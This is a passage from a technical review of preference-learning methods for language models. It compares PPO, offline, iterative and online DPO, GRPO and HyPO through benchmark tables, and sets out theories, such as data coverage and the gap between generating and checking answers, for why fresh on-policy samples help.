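| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 |
| With large batches as well | 42.3 |
| With a moving-average reference as well | 44.4 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread, so a few extreme values do not dominate an update. Large batches (512 responses by default) make the gradient estimate less noisy. The moving-average reference slowly follows the policy, which weakens the pull towards the original supervised model.

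Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of these problems, 16 points more than basic PPO but 10 points fewer than the full version. KL direction does not explain the gap between the two PPO versions, since the basic version also trains on its own samples towards a reverse-KL objective. The full version's additions mattered much less in dialogue, where they raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

### Dialogue

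The dialogue experiments used Llama-2-7B and the 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic-HH. The OpenAssistant reward model, used only for evaluation, scored the supervised model at 0.532, DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

Direct comparisons showed smaller differences. Human raters preferred PPO to offline DPO by 45% to 29%, and to iterative DPO by 38% to 33%, with the rest tied. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO 36 times and iterative DPO 28 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

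The PPO and DPO arms differed in more than fresh samples and the reward model. PPO trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, while DPO trained for two epochs at 1e-6. The team tuned DPO's batch size, but selected PPO's checkpoint by its reward on a validation set. Iterative DPO is closer to PPO because it also uses a learned reward model, but it refreshes its samples only between rounds.

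A test of different values of β bears more directly on KL direction:

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |

At β = 0, PPO has no KL penalty, so RLHF is not equivalent to fitting π* by reverse KL. PPO still kept nearly all of its lead over DPO in dialogue. At β = 0.2, where the equivalence holds, most of the lead disappeared. This lead therefore does not depend on fitting π* by reverse KL, though maximising reward alone can also concentrate the policy on fewer responses.

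### Programming

Programming tasks remove one source of error, because tests can check whether a program works. PPO received a reward of 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO on APPS, the starting model wrote five programs per problem and the tests decided which were correct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts:

| Model and difficulty | Supervised | Iterative DPO | PPO |
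|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Code Llama 13B, introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| Code Llama 34B, introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| Code Llama 34B, competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO never improved on the supervised model, and PPO did so only for the two larger models. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO falls short even with a nearly perfect judge. However, the two methods trained on very different samples. PPO made up to 16 passes over the problems, generating new programs each time, while DPO stopped after one pass because it was already getting worse.

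If none of the five programs worked, the team also used a correct solution from the data set as the chosen response. On hard problems, DPO therefore often compared a solution from the data set with the model's own failed attempt. Yan and colleagues found that a similar mixture performed poorly in mathematics. The programming results show that this version of iterative DPO failed, but fully online DPO could have done better.

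The gap was widest on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. The 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, offline DPO 0.0%, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. PPO therefore gained 7.2 percentage points over the supervised model it started from. The paper's introduction reports an increase from 16.4% to 22.4%, but the 16.4% is the score of AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters.

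After offline DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the data set, the model wrote meaningless code. A good forward-KL fit would not do this, because π* only reweights the supervised model's outputs, giving working programs more weight. The collapse looks more like the failures on unlikely rejected responses discussed earlier, but the team did not track which outputs gained probability.

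The starting model affected PPO much less than DPO. On APPS, PPO solved 13.8% of problems when it started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and 15.1% when it started from the model after supervised training. The same change raised DPO from 0.24% to 12.8%. PPO can replace its early samples as the model improves, while DPO depends on how well its preference pairs match the starting policy.

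### The average gap on ordinary benchmarks

Programming competitions are an extreme case. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods on five preference data sets. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged six categories of skill:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
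| Anthropic-HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

The supervised model scored 56.8. PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO was statistically significant, but it varied between skills. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 better at reasoning, where it more often wrote out its steps, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but this lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 79.4 against DPO's 67.3. On the other four data sets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower than DPO's on average.

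The choice of data had a much larger effect. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 data sets. Other changes to PPO had small effects on the overall score:

| Change to PPO on UltraFeedback | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model grows from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| 13-billion reward model trains on a broader mix of pairs | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Policy also trains on mathematics and coding prompts | 62.2 | 61.9 |

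Targeted prompts helped more on a single task. PPO reached 62% on the test set of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set. The supervised model reached 46%. Offline DPO cannot use such prompts without preference pairs for them. PPO's ability to learn from extra prompts is a practical advantage, but it would confound a comparison of losses, so Ivison and colleagues used the same prompts and labelled pairs for both methods in their main comparison.

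The methods still differed in several ways:

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Stored pairs | One new response per prompt |
| Source of reward | Implicit, from the policy | Separate 13-billion-parameter model |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| β | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 5e-7 | 1e-6 |

The team tuned both methods in pilot runs on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, so unequal tuning probably does not explain the lead. PPO needed far more computation and spent over 95% of its training time generating responses. The 0.7-point lead cannot be attributed to KL direction, because the samples and the source of reward also differed.

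A smaller test varied how old PPO's samples were. The standard version generated 64 responses before each update. A faster version generated 512 and then made eight updates, so the last update used responses from a policy seven updates old. This cut training time from 60 to 12 hours and lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. Offline DPO had scored 61.0 on the same data.

Slightly stale samples could thus remove almost all of PPO's lead, with the reward model, loss and number of training examples unchanged. This is better evidence that on-policy sampling matters than the main comparison, but the drop of 0.6 points is small. A run with the standard settings scored 61.7 in this test and 62.2 in the main comparison, so variation between runs may be nearly as large. Generating four responses per prompt recovered half of the drop, and training took 32 hours.

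### Online DPO against GRPO

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It uses the difference as the advantage in PPO's clipped update, so it does not need PPO's value network, which predicts expected reward.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with DPO while varying how often DPO drew responses from an updated policy. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For math problems, a program checked the final answers, and DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For ordinary instructions, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and DPO paired the best with the worst.

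In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training. In semi-online DPO, the generating model received the policy's new parameters every s updates. Fully online DPO is the case s = 1. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with a GPT-4 judge, and the score on Arena-Hard, another test of instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge:

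| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

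Offline DPO scored 4.4 points below GRPO on Math500, while online DPO scored 0.6 points above it. On Arena-Hard, training DPO online closed 76% of its 16.1-point gap with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it turned a 22.0-point deficit into a 7.9-point lead. Neither online DPO nor GRPO was consistently better across the three benchmarks.

On mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, so they did not need to come from the latest policy. On instruction following, refreshing every 100 updates (s = 100) was unstable with the chosen settings. More frequent refreshing improved Arena-Hard scores, but AlpacaEval 2 scores showed no clear trend.

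### What else changed with the samples

The instruction runs give the better controlled comparison of offline and online DPO, with the same β, learning rate, reward model and fixed reference model. However, they do not fully separate the effect of fresh data from that of more data. The runs used 1,000 prompts and up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, enough for 48 passes. Online DPO could collect a new pair for a prompt on every pass, while offline DPO reused the same pair. A control with 48 stored pairs per prompt from the starting model would have separated the two effects. Selecting checkpoints on held-out prompts limits the damage from repetition, but offline DPO still has fewer distinct pairs to learn from. Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data test suggests, however, that more data alone would not close such a gap.

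In the mathematics experiments, offline DPO also kept the reference model fixed, while online and semi-online DPO updated it together with the generating model. When Lanchantin and colleagues stopped updating it in online DPO, responses became very short and the validation reward fell. The reported gain over offline DPO therefore includes the benefit of updating the reference model.

Online DPO and GRPO also differed in β, which was 0.1 on mathematics and 0.01 on instructions for DPO but 0.001 on both for GRPO. If a correct answer earns one more unit of reward than an incorrect one, GRPO's target multiplies the correct answer's probability relative to the incorrect one's by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the KL penalty hardly matters. GRPO also trained on the whole group of responses, while DPO used only two and ignored the size of the difference in their rewards.

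The team tested whether the extra responses had any effect by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one and averaging the DPO losses. This did not substantially change the mathematics results, and adding a GRPO loss made no clear difference either. GRPO's own score on Math500 rose from 55.7% to 58.1% when the group grew from four to eight responses, then fell to 57.6% with 12.

Online training also largely avoided the drop in chosen responses' log-probabilities that often accompanies offline DPO. Adding a loss to keep these responses probable did not help, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the drop already being small. These results support the prediction that fresh pairs limit likelihood displacement, at least in these mathematics runs.

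### Why the losses can behave alike

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the similarity between online DPO and GRPO. The paper proves that their gradients contain the same pairwise contrasts when rewards are binary and GRPO does not clip its updates. Suppose that m of K responses are correct. GRPO then moves the parameters in the direction

(√(m(K − m))/K)·(ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

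where ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ are the average gradients of log π for the correct and incorrect responses. DPO uses ∇log π(y₊) − ∇log π(y₋) for one pair, so averaging over all pairs with equal weight gives the same contrast.

The weights differ because GRPO's factor depends on how many responses in the group are correct, while DPO's weight falls as the policy learns to separate the two responses relative to the reference model. With eight responses, GRPO's factor is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if one is correct. It is zero if all or none are correct, and DPO cannot form a pair in those cases either. The formula assumes that GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation. Lanchantin and colleagues did not do this, which changes the factor to m(K − m)/K², but the difference between GRPO and DPO remains.

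This result makes the near-tie less surprising, because DPO with fresh pairs approximately follows a reverse-KL gradient, so both methods may fit in much the same direction. The comparison suggests that the DPO formula itself is not the main cause of offline DPO's deficit, but it does not separate the benefit of fresh samples from their effect on the direction of the fit.

At s = 100, DPO did well even though its samples were up to 99 updates old, which is modest evidence that it does not need the exact reverse-KL gradient. But with a learning rate of 1e-6, the policy may have changed too little over those updates for the gradient to differ much.

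### Later comparisons

At least one later study, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a gap rather than a tie. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.8% on three mathematics benchmarks when trained with iterative DPO, 52.5% with PPO and 56.3% with GRPO. Most of the gap between iterative DPO and PPO came from Minerva Math, where iterative DPO scored 31.2% and PPO 39.3%. The two were level on Olympiad Bench.

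Iterative DPO ran in a different codebase, so its implementation may have contributed to the deficit. GRPO and PPO shared a codebase and both sampled from the policy, yet the gap between them was as large as the gap between PPO and iterative DPO. In the study's tests, much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE came from skipping prompts whose sampled responses were all wrong. Such choices can matter as much as switching from a pairwise loss to reinforcement learning.

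A comparison outside language modelling found that the ranking of online DPO and GRPO can depend on training time. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained discrete flow models, which generate output by gradually refining it, with an image-preference reward and no KL regularisation. Online DPO's reward rose faster than GRPO's at first, then declined steadily after 700 training steps. Both methods used the same number of refinement steps, but the DPO version relied on a mathematical bound to make training efficient, so ordinary online DPO may not show the same decline.

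Equalising the samples can also put GRPO at a disadvantage. *Humanline* (2025) compared GRPO with online DPO using groups of only two responses, which reduces GRPO's normalised advantages to 1 and −1. The paper notes that this prevents GRPO from using the size of the rewards, which is one of its strengths. *Humanline* refreshed the samples about every 32 steps and found that this did not reduce performance.

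Lanchantin and colleagues varied the refresh interval only for DPO, because they kept GRPO strictly on-policy. Old samples cause a particular problem for policy-gradient methods, which often reweight responses to correct for changes in the policy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few very large weights can dominate the updates. Their corrections kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always need fresh responses at every step, if the method can handle older ones.

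Fresh samples also help less when a method learns only from successes. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates the model's correct answers and has no negative gradient. On a synthetic counting task, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 77.8% of test problems after GRPO and 66.9% after fine-tuning on samples from the starting model. Three rounds of new samples raised the second figure to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap.

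All arms used the same prompts and answer checker, and GRPO had no KL penalty. Poor tuning of the fine-tuning baseline is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead, because its settings were chosen from a 27-run search while GRPO used a single recipe. GRPO sampled 19,200 responses and iterated fine-tuning sampled 14,016, but GRPO's lead over single-round fine-tuning was similar on other prompt sets where the response counts were equal. The remaining gap is consistent with fresh samples helping more when training also makes failed responses less likely. However, GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times and iterated fine-tuning only three times, so refreshing the fine-tuning samples more often might also have narrowed the gap.

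## Two theories of why fresh samples help: coverage and easier checking

When a reward model trained on the stored pairs labels fresh samples, it adds no new human judgements. By the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory, using a reward model can lose information about what people want but cannot add any. In principle, one could even work out the best policy from the reward model without sampling from that policy.

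There are two main theories of why fresh samples help. The coverage theory is that fresh samples include responses missing from the stored pairs, so training can correct those responses. The other theory is that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one, so the benefit comes mainly from the reward model, and sampling is a practical way to turn its judgements into a policy.

### Global and local coverage

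In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare how much coverage each method needs. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference model, and they measure coverage by the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a constant, C_global, for every response and every policy. Local coverage requires it to stay below a constant, C_local, only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

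Global coverage is a very strong condition. If the policy can be any distribution, C_global is at least 1 divided by the probability of the reference model's rarest response. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so C_global would be at least 10¹⁵.

Suppose that both methods have learned a reward whose mean squared error is at most ε on the reference model's responses. For DPO this is the implicit reward. The policy's shortfall from the best possible J is then at most of the order of

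DPO: C_global·√ε

RLHF: C_local·√ε

To see why, let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one and π̂ the policy that maximises the objective with r̂ in place of r. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* when r̂ gives the scores,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] − E_π̂[r − r̂]

The right-hand side contains the reward errors on responses that π* and π̂ generate, but training controls those errors only on the reference model's responses. If a policy generates a response C times as often as the reference model does, an error on that response can count C times as much.

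RLHF can use the smaller constant because its policy must stay close to the reference model. The policy's average reward under r̂, minus the KL penalty, must be at least as high as the reference model's, whose penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy can gain at most 2R in average reward, so KL(π̂‖π_ref) is at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward is a log-ratio and can be arbitrarily large on a response that the reference model rarely generates.

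Local coverage can still be hard to satisfy. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on KL divergence is 20 nats, which would let a policy always give a response that the reference model writes once in 485 million attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence allows exponentially large ratios, so they have to assume that C_local is reasonably small.

### What an offline penalty misses

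Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs global coverage uses three responses, as did an earlier example by Xu and colleagues. That example assumed noiseless preference labels, which imply an infinite difference in reward. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when rewards are bounded and the implicit reward is almost exactly right on the stored responses.

For example, suppose the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The rewards of y₁ and y₂ are equal, and β is 0.1. If a policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.452 each and y₃ the remaining 0.095, its implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are off by only 0.01.

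| Quantity | Needs samples from the policy? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between y₁ and y₂ | No | 0, the correct value |
| Average of log(π/π_ref) on stored responses | No | −0.10 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | No | 0.10 |
| KL(π‖π_ref), the RLHF penalty | Yes | 4.1 |

The stored pairs don't show that the policy writes y₃ about one time in ten. The DPO loss is at its minimum, and a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), which some variants of DPO add, would hardly change. The RLHF penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so y₃ accounts for most of it. A penalty computed on stored pairs cannot restrain the policy on a response that never appears in them.

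In the original proof, the reference model gives y₃ zero probability, which makes the penalty infinite and J minus infinity. Language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so their penalty is finite. Here it is only about 0.41 units of reward. The greater danger is that y₃ may be a bad answer, and nobody has compared it with any other.

RLHF would also fail if its reward model gave y₃ an enormous score. The theorem excludes this by assuming bounded scores, which developers often enforce by clipping or normalising rewards.

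### Fresh samples without labels

The remedy that Song and colleagues propose uses fresh samples only to compute the penalty. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) minimises

L_DPO + λ·KL(π‖π_ref)

where λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. Each update takes the DPO loss from stored pairs, then has the policy write new responses and estimates the KL divergence from them. Nobody labels these responses, so HyPO needs no reward model.

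The team trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO, although the team trained only the last four layers.

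HyPO isolates one use of on-policy samples because it keeps DPO's preference pairs, labels and loss, and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses. This penalty improved results on summaries by 4 to 6 points. However, a higher β would also have kept DPO closer to the reference model, so without a comparison at equal KL, some of the gain could come from a stronger penalty rather than from computing it on fresh samples. HyPO's win rates on summaries remained below those reported for PPO, so the lack of this penalty in DPO probably does not explain the whole gap between DPO and PPO.

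### Learning about responses outside the data

Training on stored pairs can also improve the probabilities of responses outside those pairs. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose scores depend linearly on those features. Suppose all three start with equal probability and the data contain only a preference for the second over the first. Moving the weights one unit in the direction that separates this pair changes the scores by −½, 0 and +½, so the probabilities become 19%, 31% and 51%.

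Both stored responses have lost probability to one that is not in the data. If this third response is the best, as in the original example, training should produce this shift. In this setting, the data can provide coverage without containing every response, as long as they vary the right features.

### Coverage that improves with every batch

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) define coverage in terms of features and track how it changes during training. In their model, each policy is the starting policy with its probabilities multiplied by exp(θ·φ(y)) and rescaled, where φ(y) lists the response's features and θ their weights. The target policy has weights θ*, and a policy's error, e, is the distance between θ and θ*.

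A coverage number, C(e), compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the sampling policy. It is calculated for the worst sampling policy within distance e of the target. When C(e) is large, sampled pairs rarely differ in the features that matter, so each comparison provides little information.

Each round of on-policy DPO fits a new policy to n newly labelled pairs from the current one. Leaving out logarithms, the proof bounds the new error by

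e_next² ≤ c·C(e)/n

where c is a constant. A policy closer to the target has a smaller C, so the next batch is more informative even though it is no larger. An offline method always has the starting policy's coverage.

Suppose, for example, that C(e) = e^(2e), where the base is 2.718, the starting error is 3 and c/n is 0.01. The offline column assumes that the same formula applies with fixed coverage and that each new batch adds to the data:

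| Batches used | On-policy error | Offline error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The offline method would need about 315 batches to reach an error of 0.11. If each batch had fewer than about 45% as many pairs, the bound after the first round would be above 3, so it would no longer guarantee any improvement.

The general theorem has the same form. If the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to the starting coverage number, C, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. With bounded rewards and leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of labelled pairs needed for an error of δ is

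offline: at least C/δ²

on-policy: the larger of R²/δ² and C·log(R/δ)

where R now limits the distance between the policies and the target. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and δ is 0.1, these formulas give 1,000,000 pairs offline and about 39,000 on-policy.

The theorem does not fully solve the original puzzle, because it assumes that every new batch receives correct preference labels. Under that assumption, on-policy sampling collects new human information where it is most useful. If a reward model supplies the labels instead, the policy converges quickly to that model's target, including any errors it learned from the stored pairs.

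In the experiments, a reward model labelled the pairs for both methods. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over pairs from the starting model raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds with new pairs raised it to 45.4%. However, the on-policy run used three times as many distinct pairs, and the theory measures efficiency by the number of labelled pairs.

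Samples that don't come from the policy can improve coverage too. Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution designed to vary all the features. Developers could generate that half before training begins.

### When reward learning should change nothing

Coverage cannot explain the gap by itself if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and direct likelihood fitting then have the same solutions, whatever the coverage of the data. The argument has three steps:

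1. A reward model and DPO both maximise the likelihood of the recorded verdicts. One searches over reward functions and the other over the implicit rewards of policies. If the two sets are the same, their best fits are the same.
2. The best reward function, r̂, is therefore the implicit reward of the best DPO policy, up to a constant. The target distribution for r̂ is that DPO policy.
3. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*) for this target. Since the policy can represent the target exactly, the minimum is zero and training returns the DPO policy.

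With a reference model, the theorem also assumes that the network can represent the best-fitting policies. It requires both methods to reach their optimum exactly.

The theorem is compatible with the coverage results because Song and colleagues allow the two methods different reward functions. They bound the reward model's scores but leave DPO's implicit rewards unbounded.

### The controlled comparison

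To approximate the theorem's conditions, Swamy and colleagues started the policy and the reward model from the same supervised Pythia checkpoint and trained them on the same TL;DR pairs. They used the DPO loss with the same settings for offline and online training.

For online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model selected the best and the worst as a pair. The policy generated all of these summaries before training began, so "online" here means one new batch rather than continuous sampling. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, in per cent, averaged over three seeds with GPT-4o as the judge:

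| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same starting model and number of updates. Bias in the GPT-4o judge probably does not explain the difference, because an online round after offline DPO also improved a regularised likelihood objective that does not use GPT-4o.

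The training pairs also differed in quality, though, because the best and worst of 25 samples are usually further apart than the two responses in an ordinary stored pair. The Delta Learning experiments showed that a larger quality gap can itself improve DPO.

### The explanations that the team rejects

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations and argue against four of them:

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
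|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | They contain no new information about human preferences |
| Offline methods cannot keep the policy near the reference model | Both arms used the same penalty; HyPO still trails PPO; SimPO works well without a reference model |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points |
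| Reward models make better use of varied data | With pairs from the supervised model alone, an online round still raised the DPO model from 56.8% to 65.2% |

The case against the second explanation, the coverage theory, is weaker than it appears from the table. Both arms used the same penalty formula, but it restrains the policy only on the responses in its training pairs, and the two arms trained on different responses.

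The team did not reject the fifth explanation, that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses than implicit ones do. Separate reward models were better even on held-out pairs like those in training. The 1.4-billion-parameter separate model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. A low β can lower the implicit reward's likelihood by pulling predicted probabilities towards one half, but it does not change how responses rank. The separate model also chose better summaries when the team used each reward to pick the best of up to 25. These results did not explain why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

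### A simple reward narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues propose that the difference comes from a gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, a function that recognises good answers is simpler than one that produces them, as in the earlier example of a puzzle whose solution is quick to check but hard to find.

The theory also relies on the fact that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Training a reward model can then find a simple reward that fits the pairs, and reinforcement learning finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. The two stages search only over policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches over all policies.

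A second theorem shows that if the policy can represent the target for every simple reward, RLHF gives the same result as maximum likelihood over the smaller set of these target policies. Offline training would do just as well if it could search only that set, but there is no obvious way to impose that restriction without learning the reward first.

DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty, even though it is mathematically a reward. It is built from next-token probabilities, which must account for the rest of the response, so learning it requires learning to generate responses.

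### Tasks without an online advantage

The theory predicts that online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this prediction, both with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, which required little planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the pairs of summaries. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and a further online round raised this to only 23.2%.

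The other test kept summaries at full length but made them hard to check. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one human-written reference. A reward model without access to that reference can score accurately only if it can predict the reference's wording, and a model that could predict the wording could also write the summary. Offline DPO scored 0.354. Adding an online round gave 0.352, and adding a second offline pass gave 0.358.

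Both results fit the theory but could have other explanations. There are also far fewer possible two-word summaries, which makes coverage easier. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples, so offline DPO had the large differences in quality that only online DPO had in the main comparison.

Varying the size of the reward model gives more direct evidence that summaries are easy to check. For the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a much smaller reward model selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Larger reward models did not help the 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, although larger policies wrote better summaries.

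In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit reward models often generalise worse than separate ones trained on the same data, but they challenge this account's claim that this happens because an implicit reward model must also be able to generate answers. They instead link the weakness to token-level changes. If they are right, a separate reward model may still be better, but not because generating answers is hard.

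### Which method wins under each mismatch

The equivalence between RLHF and DPO can also fail because one of the networks cannot represent what it needs to learn. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the consequences for unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy, π* | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
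| The true reward but not π* | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| π* but not the true reward | DPO reaches π*; RLHF can do worse |
| Neither, with matching sets of rewards | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with one set of rewards larger | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

The results that one method "can" do better are proved by example, so they do not show how often it does better or by how much. The gap that online DPO leaves in the second row can be tiny, as in the earlier three-response example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1.

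Online DPO can win in the fourth row because its pairs are sampled from the current policy. A reward model that cannot be accurate everywhere has to trade off accuracy across the stored responses, while online DPO can fit its implicit reward to the current policy's responses if the new labels are correct.

Real systems could fall into more than one row. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, which raises the risk of an inadequate reward model. But Shi and colleagues argue that when the two networks are the same size, the policy is more likely to be inadequate, because its next-token probabilities have to account for future rewards.

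They tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but froze most of the reward model. It also did better when they restricted both, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

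### Fewer samples for a sparse reward

A separate reward model can also have an advantage when both networks can represent everything they need. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses and a sparse reward, meaning only a few of many features affect the part of the reward that depends on the first token.

The next table gives a small example. Only A earns a reward as the first token, worth 1 unit. A good second token earns 2 more, but the reference model's chance of writing it depends on the first token. With β = 1, the policy has to adjust the log-probability of each first token by the value in the last column, up to a shared constant:

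| First token | Reward for the first token | Chance of a good second token | Value for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 1.49 |
| B | 0 | 30% | 1.07 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 1.43 |
| D | 0 | 80% | 1.81 |

The reward model has to learn only one non-zero number for the first token, while the policy has to learn a different value for every token because its values combine the reward with the reference model's probabilities. Even though A is the only first token with a reward of its own, the policy should increase D's probability more than A's.

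With d features, of which k matter, and n preference pairs, the squared errors of the learned rewards satisfy, up to constants and minor terms,

reward model: at most √(k·log d / n)

DPO: at least d/n

If d is 10,000, k is 10 and n is 100,000, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.1. The theorem guarantees that the reward model is better only when data are limited. In this example, the guarantee ends at about 1.1 million pairs, where the bounds cross. The proof also gives the reward model a penalty that favours sparse solutions, and ordinary reward models have no such penalty.

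In its experiment, the team trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, with neither an artificial task nor this special penalty. The separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

### Where the theories differ

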